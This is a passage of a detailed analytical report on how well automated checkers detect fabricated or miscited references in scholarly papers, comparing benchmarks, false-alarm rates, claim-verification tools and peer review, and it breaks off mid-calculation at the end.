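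*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how much the rule for flagging a reference matters. Its benchmark (a standard test set) has 2,526 references, mostly from machine learning. The genuine ones come from the computing index DBLP, and the researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references in up to 14 ways. They looked up each title in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, then applied different rules to the same search results. They also tested their own checker, bibtex-updater, both alone and with an LLM that investigates the references bibtex-updater can't settle.

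Applied to 10,000 references with 50 faulty ones, their rates give these results:

| Rule for flagging a reference | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three databases lacks the title | 42 | 7,254 | 0.6% |
| Fewer than half of them have it | 21 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| All three lack it | 13 | 488 | 2.5% |
| bibtex-updater: databases lack the work, or a record contradicts the reference | 41 | 507 | 7.5% |
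| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unsettled cases | 49 or 50 | 368 | 12% |

Every database has gaps, so a tool that treats absence from any one database as a sign of fabrication flags most genuine references. Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title cuts false alarms by a factor of fifteen. It also misses three quarters of the faulty references, mainly because many of them give the title of a real work but get another detail wrong. Comparing the other details with the database record, as bibtex-updater does, catches most of these.

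The last two rows are a best case. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's fault categories, so they call its results an upper bound. They also accepted a genuine reference into the benchmark only if at least two databases listed its title, which makes false alarms less likely for any tool that searches databases.

The two-stage design shows how to use an LLM sparingly. In one part of the benchmark, bibtex-updater settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed only the other 237 to the LLM. When GPT-5.1 instead searched the databases for every reference, it wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

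A stricter threshold is simpler, but it can easily remove a larger share of the correct flags than of the false alarms. Neralla and colleagues ran the AtomGPT checker on the 100 invented references from NeurIPS 2025. It rated 66 of them "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", and verified the other six. A journal that acted on both ratings would catch 94 of these references, and one that acted only on "likely hallucinated" would catch 66. By the formula above, the stricter policy improves precision only if it removes more than 30% of the false alarms. This test can't show whether it does, because it included no real references that the checker could flag by mistake.

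Ranking manuscripts by risk is a better use of limited staff time. In *Nature*'s analysis, journalists looked only at the 100 papers with the highest risk scores and confirmed invented references in 65 of them, although perhaps 2% of the whole sample contained any. A journal could likewise start with manuscripts in which several references fail the automatic check. The drawback, as in *Nature*'s analysis, is that manuscripts with only one invented reference rank low.

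Frontiers' tool flags only around 5% of manuscripts. If a typical manuscript has 40 references and errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.13% per reference would wrongly flag 5% of manuscripts. At Hallucinator's rate of 39%, practically every manuscript would be flagged. So either the Frontiers tool has a false-alarm rate hundreds of times lower than the open tools had in Badalova and Mayr's test, or it flags a manuscript only when several references look bad. Either approach would probably lower its recall, which Frontiers hasn't published.

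Two AI conferences had people check the references that their software flagged. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, reported that its checker had a "significant false positive rate". Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, reviewed the flagged references first, and then the program chairs checked all of them again. At least three people looked at a flagged paper before the conference rejected it. ACL had experts confirm that each flagged reference in its accepted papers did not exist. This human review can make the final decisions very accurate, but it doesn't reduce the number of flags that somebody has to read.

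### The CiteAudit benchmark

*CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame, is the largest public comparison that includes a commercial reference checker. It tested eight systems on two sets of references. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made from real references by changing the title (1,000), the authors (1,000), or the journal, year or identifier (500). The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones that they found in papers and manuscripts.

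At least two members of the team checked each reference against databases, publishers' websites and Google Scholar. The team discarded any reference it couldn't agree on, which presumably removed some of the cases a journal would find hardest. It also counted a reference to a real work as a fake if the authors or journal were wrong, so the fakes include many corrupted references to real works.

| System | Recall, generated set | False-alarm rate, generated set | Recall, real-world set | False-alarm rate, real-world set |
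|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 50.1% | 38.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |

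GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in the generated set, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references in the real-world set. This may be because the generated set's genuine references came from clean official records, whereas authors abbreviate, mistype and leave things out. That would also explain why GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly every genuine reference in the generated set and did far better on the real-world ones.

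Yuan and colleagues found that the general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, and that it was unclear where the models got their evidence. All of these models are older than the GPT-6 generation, so the table is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

CiteAudit's own system first checks whether it has already verified a reference. If not, it searches the web and reads the pages it finds, then tries Google Scholar if the case is still unresolved. An LLM compares the reference with the evidence. On the real-world set, where 14% of the references were faulty, 75% of the system's flags were right. If only 50 of 10,000 references were faulty, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 48 correct flags and 513 false alarms, so only 8.5% of flags would be right.

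The system's results have also changed between versions of the paper. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, the system originally caught all 467 real-world fake references, with 100 false alarms. In the revised paper, it catches 444, with 149 false alarms. The original system used Qwen3-VL for all its reasoning, while the revised one uses Gemini 3 Flash for the final judgment, which may account for the difference. The developers evaluated both versions themselves, using their own test.

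Four models in the table have almost exactly the same false-alarm rate on both sets. Mixtral, for example, flagged 940 of 3,586 genuine references (26.21%) in one set and 757 of 2,889 (26.20%) in the other. Even if a model's true rate is the same on both sets, chance would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, but for all four models the difference is less than 0.04 points. Yuan and colleagues interpret the consistency between the sets as evidence that the generated fakes are realistic. But agreement this close is more puzzling than reassuring, and the real-world results deserve less weight than the size of the benchmark suggests until somebody reproduces them.

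### Why test results don't transfer to journals

A journal can't reliably estimate a tool's performance by combining recall and false-alarm rates from a test with its own base rate of faulty references. In principle, neither rate depends on how many references are faulty, but in practice both depend on many other factors. GPTZero's false-alarm rate was 17% on one set of genuine references and 47% on another in the same study. A medical journal that receives Word files, or a history journal whose authors cite archives, has no reason to expect either figure.

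The rates also change over time. Kim and colleagues sent the same references to Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026, with the same instructions and settings. Its recall rose from 75% to 91% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%, apparently because something had changed even though the model name had not. The results also depend on database access. In one of their test runs, at least one search failed to finish for 54% of the references. After they fixed the access keys and slowed down the requests, this fell to 10%. A journal that runs its checker at a busy time may get more flags because of failed database searches.

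### What suspicious references turned out to be

An audit of computing education research from September 2026, *Testing Our Foundations*, shows what people find when they follow up flags on ordinary published papers. Paul Denny of the University of Auckland and colleagues took 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021. Software linked 39,620 of them to records in the digital library of the ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists), and compared the authors. It found 1,278 apparent mismatches. In 450 of these it had simply linked the reference to the wrong record, often because a blog post or news article had a similar title. The researchers sorted the other 828 by cause:

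| Cause | References |
|---|---|
| The library's data were wrong and the published PDF was correct | 229 |
| Error in the authors, such as a missing or invented name | 225 |
| Acceptable variation in how the reference was written | 188 |
| Report by a working group or task force, which people cite in many forms | 150 |
| Typing error or other apparent human mistake | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

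The most common cause was an error in the database. One author's name, Chesñevar, appeared in the library's data as "Ches nevar", presumably because the software that produced the data couldn't handle the letter ñ. A checker that relies on such a record will flag the correct spelling as an error.

Denny and colleagues then looked for fabrications among the 225 references with author errors and another 239 that named a computing education venue but had no match in Semantic Scholar. After repeated manual searches, they confirmed 30 references with fabricated details, in 14 papers. Only 13 of the 30 seemed to be wholly invented. The other 17 gave the title of a real work with at least some false authors. One has the correct title, conference and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" but lists three prominent researchers who didn't write the paper.

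The software raised 1,517 flags in total (1,278 + 239), and 30 of them (2%) led to a fabrication. Only 13 (0.9%) led to a work that doesn't exist. This is close to the 1% in the base-rate example, even though the tools, papers and methods are different.

The 30 are a minimum. The researchers required positive evidence of fabrication, such as a page range that doesn't exist. Of the 73,968 references with no ACM record, they examined only those that cited the field's own venues, so they would have missed invented articles in psychology or education journals. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected.

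### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms fall mostly on authors whose sources are badly indexed. Kim and colleagues averaged the false-alarm rates of 18 checkers for genuine papers from five leading AI conferences:

| Conference | Average false-alarm rate | Do the references have DOIs? |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 44% | None |
| ICLR | 36% | None |
| NeurIPS | 32% | None |
| AAAI | 13% | All |
| CVPR | 9% | All |

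All five conferences are prestigious and publish in English, so the quality of the papers can't explain the gap. The checkers did even worse on very recent work. Of the 18 checkers, 15 flagged all 35 of the benchmark's genuine preprints from February 2026. LLMs are especially prone to this error because they tend to treat papers that appeared after their training data ended as suspect. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% for papers from 2021–2023 to 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025.

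Authors in other fields probably fare worse, for several reasons:

- Regional journals may not deposit their metadata with Crossref, and references to such journals were among the cases that *Nature*'s journalists left undecided.
- An author who cites a work in another language may translate its title, and the database has only the original. ICLR gives this as a typical cause of false alarms.
- Books and book chapters often have no DOI, and different editions have different years and publishers.
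- Older works may exist only on paper or as a scan with faulty text recognition.
- Reports from governments, charities and professional bodies often have no named authors and appear in no scholarly index.

None of these tests gives a separate false-alarm rate for any of these groups, so how much worse the tools perform on them is unknown. Kim and colleagues say that their results don't apply to references in other languages or to the humanities, where books and archives dominate, and that anyone using a checker there should measure its false alarms first.

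An author who gets a false alarm must at least prove that the source exists, and may face a delay or a rejection. Kim and colleagues propose that journals send the evidence with each flag and drop the flag once the author supplies a working identifier or a database record. That would quickly clear a new preprint, but it wouldn't help someone who cites a 1950s agricultural report that was flagged because it has neither. For such works, journals would also have to accept a library catalogue entry or a photograph of the title page.

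People, like the software, sometimes mistake real papers for fabricated ones. When Kim and colleagues rechecked their benchmark, they found real papers that they had labelled as hallucinated. They asked three LLMs to judge 52 of these papers along with 80 fabrications from real incidents. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the fabrications but only 33% of the real papers. Agreement among several checkers is therefore weak evidence that an obscure reference is fake, because they can all be wrong for the same reason.

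### Tools without a public test

CiteAudit provides the only independent test of GPTZero's reference checker discussed here, and the checker did poorly. GPTZero says in a technical report that it designed the checker to recognise errors typical of AI and to treat ordinary human mistakes differently, whereas CiteAudit counts both as fakes. The checker may therefore have taken some of the 129 real-world fakes it missed for human error, but that wouldn't explain its 1,358 false alarms. GPTZero also warns that a flag doesn't guarantee that an AI system invented the reference.

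None of these tests covers Veracity or the in-house tools of Frontiers and other publishers. *Nature*'s journalists came closest to an outside check of Veracity when they reviewed the 100 papers it rated most suspicious, and their review suggests that its strongest warnings are usually right. But editors who use Veracity at submission also see its weaker warnings, and nobody outside the company has measured how many of those are false or how many invented references it misses.

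Publishers could easily estimate precision by recording how many flags their staff confirm. Recall is harder to estimate. In the base-rate example, Hallucinator accepts about 6,000 references, six of which are faulty, so an editor who rechecked 1,000 of them by hand would expect to find one faulty reference. Publishers could more practically insert known fakes into copies of real manuscripts and count how many the tool catches.

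## Faults that a search for the cited work cannot reveal

Turner's mix-up of two articles by Vicens and Bourne would get through any existence check, because the reference was correct. When a source doesn't support the sentence that cites it, researchers call this a quotation error or misquotation, even if the author paraphrased the source.

Some corrupted references also get through, depending on which details the checker compares. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models, without web search, to fill in a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. In 7,581 answers, the models named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97% of these answers and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in only 52%. When the list was wrong, typically the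 first author was correct and the model had invented the others. A checker that compares only titles, such as HalluCiteChecker, accepts a reference like this.

### How often a cited work fails to support the claim

Researchers have counted misquotations since the 1980s by reading the cited works. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

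About half of the errors are major (8.0% of all quotations), which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. In an early example, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Minor errors (7.8%) don't invalidate the claim. For example, one paper reported "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count secondary quotations (5.3%), in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source.

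On average, a paper quotes each of its references 1.56 times. A medical paper with 40 references therefore contains about 62 quotations. At these rates, ten or eleven of them would be wrong, five seriously, even if all 40 references passed an existence check.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published a much higher estimate of the total, 25.4%, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). That estimate was higher because many studies report how many references they checked but not how many quotations, which inflates the rate. If a study finds 20 errors among 100 references that the papers quote 156 times, the rate is 12.8%, not 20%. With this correction, the older studies give 17.0%, and the new analysis finds no trend over four decades, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that authors have become more careful. The correction may be too large,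 since the studies that didn't need it found an average of 21.5%.

Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, but major misquotation is clearly more common than invented references. Yin and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated in August 2025. The rate of major quotation errors in medical papers is about thirty times as high, although it is a share of quotations rather than references.

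The quotations in the 46 studies date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all are older than ChatGPT. Baethge and Jergas think theirs may be among the last estimates that AI has hardly affected. No one seems to have repeated the measurement on a similar scale for papers written since. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of AI assistance, so a repeat would now mostly sample AI-assisted work. The error rate could have risen or fallen, because a chatbot can attach a respectable source to a sentence that the source doesn't support, but it can also read a paper that the author would otherwise have cited from memory.

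### Hosseini's larger problem

Mohammad Hosseini, who called the *Lancet* audit simplistic, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit". In his view, the "bigger and more important problem" is inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations, which researchers are far from being able to detect.

The figures from before LLMs support him on the size of the inaccuracy problem, but they don't show how much of it AI causes. Bias is harder to measure, because every reference in a biased list may be real and relevant. Yin's team has some indirect evidence. They compared the genuine references in papers that also contained hallucinated ones with the reference lists of similar papers from the same month and subfield. The first group leaned towards more productive and more cited authors. The team suggests that LLMs recommend famous researchers, but calls the evidence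 suggestive. That caution seems right, because authors who don't check their references may also tend to cite only the best-known names.

Checking the listed works cannot reveal incomplete citation, as when an author omits studies that contradict a claim. Baethge and Jergas point out that none of the 46 studies counted missing citations either.

Accurate references can also spread a false claim widely. *RefVerifier* cites a 2009 study by Steven Greenberg, who traced an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. The claim gained authority without new data because papers kept citing one another.

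### How a claim check works

A claim check has to find the sentence that cites a source, obtain the source, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the citing sentence. *RefVerifier* documents each step.

The software first looks for citation markers, such as a number in brackets or a name with a year. An LLM then matches each part of the sentence to its source. In "X achieves 95% [1], while Y runs in 10 ms [2]", only the first half is a claim about source 1. The software uses fixed text patterns instead of the LLM to find cautious wording such as "suggests", so that it can accept weaker evidence for a tentative claim than for a firm one.

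Next, the software looks for a free copy of the cited work in places such as arXiv, Unpaywall and Europe PMC. It searches the text for the passages closest to the claim and gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The source directly confirms the claim |
| Partially Supported | The source confirms some of it, but the claim overstates or shifts the finding |
| Not Supported | The source contradicts the claim |
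| Not Enough Information | The tool could not reach a confident verdict from the source |

These categories fit some misquotations badly. The article that Turner cited by mistake deals with a different subject from his sentence about collaborators, so it doesn't contradict it, and the same is true of the sources in the Korsakoff example. By these definitions, both cases belong under "Not Enough Information", together with sources that do support the claim in a passage the software failed to find. In a secondary quotation, the review does contain the finding, so the verdict should be "Supported", though many researchers would count the citation as an error.

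*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design. The tool gives an LLM the citing sentence and the full text of the source, and asks it to quote, word for word, the passages that support or contradict the claim. A reader can then search the source for those quotes, which is quicker than judging the model's summary.

### Paywalls, long papers and partial support

Many sources are out of reach. *RefVerifier* found the full text of 571 of 992 references (57.6%), but the share depends heavily on the field:

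| Field | References | Full text found |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and machine learning | 275 | 86% |
| Physics | 119 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 140 | 52% |
| Biomedicine | 458 | 35% |

Of the 421 missing works, 231 had no free copy online. The software overlooked free copies of another 113, and the references to the remaining 77 lacked an identifier. Older works were harder to get than recent ones. The medical paper contained five serious misquotations, and on average the tool could read the source for fewer than two of them.

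A paywall can also produce a false accusation. Reviewers who tried *RefVerifier* reported that it sometimes retrieved only an article's free preview, didn't find the evidence there, and returned "Not Supported" instead of reporting that it couldn't read the full source. RefLens doesn't bypass paywalls either, but users can add documents they have obtained themselves. Publishers are better placed than researchers to negotiate access to one another's articles, and such agreements would probably improve claim checks in medicine more than a better model would.

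When the software does get the text, its length becomes a problem. *RefVerifier* ranked the correct passage in its top three for 98% of claims in tests on abstracts, but for 68% in tests on complete papers. An abstract has perhaps ten sentences, while a paper has hundreds, and the evidence may be in a table or a qualification near the end. Giving the LLM the whole paper at once did no better on this measure than an older method that first divided the paper into short passages and ranked them (69%).

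People also disagree about whether a cited work supports a claim. In the seven misquotation studies that measured agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but careful readers still differ, so a tool can't be expected to match their judgments fully.

### Tests of claim checks

*RefVerifier* went through four public benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Terra as its model. For this test the researchers supplied the right passages, so the results reflect only the final judgment. The benchmarks have three verdicts instead of four, and the researchers scored "Partially Supported" first as support and then as insufficient information:

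| Benchmark | Material | Correct, if partial counts as support | Correct, if partial counts as insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Claims and abstracts with clear contradictions | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | Citing sentences, with false versions written by an LLM | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | Real quotations in biomedical papers | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | Citations that the benchmark's makers distorted | 66% | 39% |

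Citation-Integrity is closest to what a medical journal would receive. The model's score on it drops by 40 points between the two columns, although its verdicts are identical and only the meaning of one label changes. An accuracy figure for a claim check is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers treated partial support.

The scores also depend on whether the software finds the right passage. On 100 quotations from Citation-Integrity, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 72–73% of the time when the researchers gave it the evidence, and 59–64% of the time when it had only three passages that the software had selected.

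The most realistic test used eight complete manuscripts with 145 pairs of a citing sentence and a source. *RefVerifier* agreed with a human annotator on 71% of the verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the annotator chose "Supported" and the tool returned "Partially Supported", which happened for 25 of 118 claims. Some of the reviewers who tried the tool also complained that small differences in terminology were enough for a partial verdict, and one would have upgraded about a third of its partial verdicts.

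If the tool downgraded correct quotations at that rate (21%), the medical paper with 62 quotations would get about eleven unnecessary warnings, assuming all the sources were available. The paper also has ten or eleven real errors, so up to half of the warnings could be useful. Open existence checkers would have a precision of around 1% at a journal where few references are invented. The tool would do far better simply because misquotation is so common. But the eight manuscripts contained mostly well-supported claims and only one person annotated them, so the test gives little idea of how many real misquotations the tool would catch.

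*DeepSciVerify* (2026) reports a higher score, a micro-F1 of 86.7 on SCitance. Because each claim gets one verdict, this is essentially the percentage correct. The system retrieves the full text only for uncertain cases and settles the other 67% without it, which would reduce the dependence on paywalled articles. However, SCitance is a fairly easy test, because the LLM that wrote its false claims often just inserted a "not", and real authors rarely misquote a source that way.

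In the evaluation of RefLens, 35 students and researchers saw a demonstration and rated the tool on a five-point scale. They gave it 4.34 for value and 4.15 for information quality and trust. The evaluation didn't measure accuracy, and Lee and colleagues leave broader accuracy tests to future work, so nobody knows yet whether that trust is justified.

The same goes for Veracity's claim check, which Grounded AI calls "Contextual Claim Analysis". The vendor's description of it has yet to be tested. In announcing the ScholarOne partnership, Hansen said the feature evaluates whether cited sources accurately support the surrounding claims, but gave no test results. Hansen also didn't say whether Veracity reads full texts or only abstracts, or what an editor sees when the source is behind a paywall.

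Ali and Elawady treat misquotation as the third and hardest level of citation fault, after nonexistent works and corrupted details. They consider current tools unreliable for checking it. They tested their own prompts only on the first two levels. For the third, they propose checking a sample of citations, starting with those that support a dissertation's central claims.

### References without an identifier

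The remaining gaps are in the evidence that existence checks and audits rely on. The *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references that had no PMID. CIDRAP calls the other 97.1 million "verified", but they include the fabricated references, so the word can only mean that the team looked them up.

Many of the excluded references must be to real works. PubMed covers biomedicine, so a medical paper's references to a statistics textbook, a government report or a sociology article usually have no PMID. The 28.5 million excluded references are a mix of real and invented ones, in unknown proportions.

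The team's later experiment suggests a way to examine them. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each title, whether or not it came with a working identifier, and found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature in OpenAlex. False alarms would be the difficulty at the scale of the audit. If the search missed just one genuine work in a thousand, 28.5 million references would produce about 28,500 false alarms, seven times the number of fabrications the audit reported.

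A journal's own checker doesn't have to exclude references without identifiers, because it can search for the title. But it has less information to search with, as does a tool that checks whether the cited work supports the claim. *RefVerifier* found the full text for 93% of references with a DOI or arXiv number, and for only 45% of those without.

### When an invented work looks real

A database entry is good evidence that a work exists only if the entry comes from the work itself. Some Google Scholar entries come only from other papers' reference lists. Yin's team accepted any title that several papers had cited, so their rule would also accept an invented work if several papers had cited it.

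MetaFilter's *The mystery of the phantom reference* quotes an article by Anne-Wil Harzing about a made-up reference that was meant only to illustrate the format the publisher Elsevier wanted. Nearly 400 articles in Web of Science, a large citation index, cite it, presumably because their authors forgot to delete the example or copied it from one another.

A more recent case is "Education Governance and Datafication", an article attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who have published together on related topics but never wrote it. It had 43 citations and its own Google Scholar entry when Tay (2025) discussed it in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. In a later post, Williamson traced the papers that cite it. Digital Humanities Now summarises that post in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*.

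How often this happens depends on whether models repeat the same inventions. Spennemann (2026) examined 137 papers connected with the Williamson and Piattoeva reference. According to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, the study found that invented references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of cases were duplicates. Two people who ask a model about the same narrow topic are likely to get the same names and keywords, and sometimes the same entire reference.

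By contrast, an experiment by Topaz and colleagues suggests that models rarely repeat an earlier fabrication. Fifty of their passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, and they tested whether the 26 models would invent it again. On average, the models' titles had a similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is low, given that even unrelated titles share many letters. Only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped. These results fit Naser's finding that a model's inventions tend to change from one run to the next.

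The two studies can both be right. Spennemann started from a reference already known to recur, so the 30% can't be a typical rate. Topaz and colleagues looked at fabricated references in general, most of which seem to appear only once. The rule Yin's team used therefore probably works for the large majority of fabricated references, but fails for the few that recur.

In all four of their collections, Yin and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that appear in other papers' reference lists but match no real publication. They warn that these entries could make the databases less reliable for detecting nonexistent references, and that future models may learn the false references from open-access papers. A checker that requires a publisher's record or a web page devoted to the work is less likely to accept such entries than one that counts citations.

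### Wrong identifiers on invented references

The suspected fabrications in the *Lancet* audit had identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. A *Retraction Watch* reader who commented on the audit attributes many of these identifiers to automatic matching by publishers or PubMed Central. This explanation is credible, because any match that linking software finds for an invented work must be a different work. Even in Denny and colleagues' audit of computing education papers, at least 1.1% of the automatic links led to the wrong record. But the reader gives no example of an invented reference that first acquired an identifier during publication, and there seems to be no published study of such cases.

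The experiment with 26 models supports the rival explanation that the models supply the wrong identifiers themselves. In 12% of all responses, the title belonged to a real paper but no identifier in the response led to it. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper. Another paired an immunotherapy title with an identifier from economics. PMIDs are plain numbers that PubMed assigns roughly in sequence, so a made-up one will often belong to some article, whereas a made-up DOI usually leads nowhere.

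This doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers had asked for a PMID or DOI, and few journals ask authors for PMIDs. Each explanation may be true of some references.

The wrongly linked papers could help show whether linking software or a model introduced the error. Linking software tends to match details such as the journal, volume and first page, so its errors should usually lead to another article in the journal that the reference names. For the Schleider reference, that would be another article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. A number that a model made up could lead to any journal. Topaz and colleagues could look for this pattern in the 4,046 references they already have. Publishers could check this more directly by comparing the reference lists that authors submitted with the online versions.

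## What peer review catches and where automatic checks fit

Most of the published papers in these audits had passed peer review. Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* analysed 100 fabricated references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

### What reviewers do with a reference list

Journals and conferences ask reviewers to judge whether the methods are sound, the results correct and the work new. Reviewers look at the reference list mainly to see whether the authors know the field and have left out anything important. They usually assume the authors have read what they cite.

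Of the 30 reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a submission of citing fake ones. The sample is small, but people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the real share of thorough checkers is probably no higher. Among all 94 respondents, 91.5% held authors primarily responsible for accurate references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. When asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44.4% said they check it privately or ignore it, so an editor may never hear about a fake that someone noticed.

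Workload explains much of why reviewers miss nonexistent references. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each, and submissions averaged about 36 references. To check every reference, each reviewer would have had to look up around 150, which would take five hours at two minutes each, and other reviewers of the same papers would have repeated the work. Reviewers are also getting scarcer relative to demand. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to GPTZero, and Hansen cites a Silverchair report showing that researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

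Spot checks by reviewers can often miss a nonexistent reference. If a manuscript has one among 40 references, and each of four reviewers looks up three at random, the chance that at least one reviewer finds it is 1 − (37/40)⁴, or 27%. In practice, reviewers look up references that seem unfamiliar, and a good fake in their own specialty may look familiar. *Is This the Real Life?* (Stringhini and Blackburn, 2026) describes a submission to ICWSM, a conference on social media research, that cited a nonexistent paper by one of the conference's own chairs. The chair had to go through their publication record to confirm that the title was very similar to that of a real paper but not the same.

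Reviewers catch some nonexistent references. ACL reports that reviewers spotted many in its 2026 submissions, though a later check found others in more than 100 accepted papers.

### What gets through at conferences

Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. About one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Some award-winning papers also had such references. The count includes references that name real works but list mostly wrong authors, so an unknown share of the counted references point to works that exist.

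Other counts for the same conferences are much lower. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, it confirmed at least 100 hallucinated references in 51 papers (1.1%), including papers with only one. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, found eleven USENIX Security papers with an invalid reference in six years. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 first-round submissions (1.8%) for citing nonexistent papers, although one would expect submissions to be worse than accepted papers.

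GPTZero's count is incomplete. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran their own tool, Hallucinator, on 50 of the affected NeurIPS papers, they confirmed 36 hallucinated references that GPTZero had not flagged. But the estimate of one in twenty could be too high, because it relies on a program's rating of "likely". The 50 NeurIPS papers had an average of 53 references. With that many references per paper, if RefChecker wrongly flagged 0.7% of genuine references at random, about 5% of papers would have two or more false alarms, which would be enough to produce the estimate even if no references were hallucinated.

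Random errors can't be the whole explanation. At this rate, they would put five or more false alarms in only about one paper in 30,000, but Russinovich and colleagues found a number of papers with five or more failures. They also found that failures increased at several of the conferences after ChatGPT's release, whereas a constant error rate would produce no increase. The share of NeurIPS papers that cite a nonexistent work is probably somewhere between 1% and 5%.

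A journal's prestige is little protection against hallucinated references. Yin and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the bottom group markedly more, but the rate in the middle eight groups ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Comparing preprints with the published versions

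These counts cover only the references left after peer review, so measuring what reviewers removed requires comparing the same paper before and after. Yin and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, traced them to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Reviewers, editors and copy-editors together removed at most the other 14.7%, since authors also delete references for their own reasons.

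The figure may be somewhat too high. Some unmatched references are to genuine works that the databases lack, and journals have no reason to remove those. If a quarter of the traced references were genuine and all of those survived, about 80% of the rest would have survived. The data also end in 2025, before some publishers had begun to check whether cited works exist, so repeating the analysis with papers from 2027 could give a different result.

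The same team studied arXiv, where moderators, assisted by automated tools, decide whether a manuscript may appear on the site. This is not peer review, and the moderators don't systematically check references. In 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the rate of hallucinated references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation.

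If these two figures describe the same period, they imply that the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the nonexistent ones. (If *x* is the rejected manuscripts' share of all references, then 4.5*x* ÷ (4.5*x* + 1 − *x*) = 0.212, which gives *x* ≈ 0.056.) Moderators kept a fifth of the nonexistent references off the site, mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

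### Why submissions look so much worse than publications

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions that publishers screen in pilot programmes as in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of such citations before publication. This appears at first to conflict with a survival rate of 85.3%.

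But the two figures describe different sets of manuscripts. The submissions include everything that the journals went on to reject, while a journal had accepted every one of the traced preprints. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of its submissions, and the manuscripts it rejects have 4.5 times as many nonexistent references as those it accepts, as on arXiv. Setting the rate in the manuscripts that it will accept to 1,

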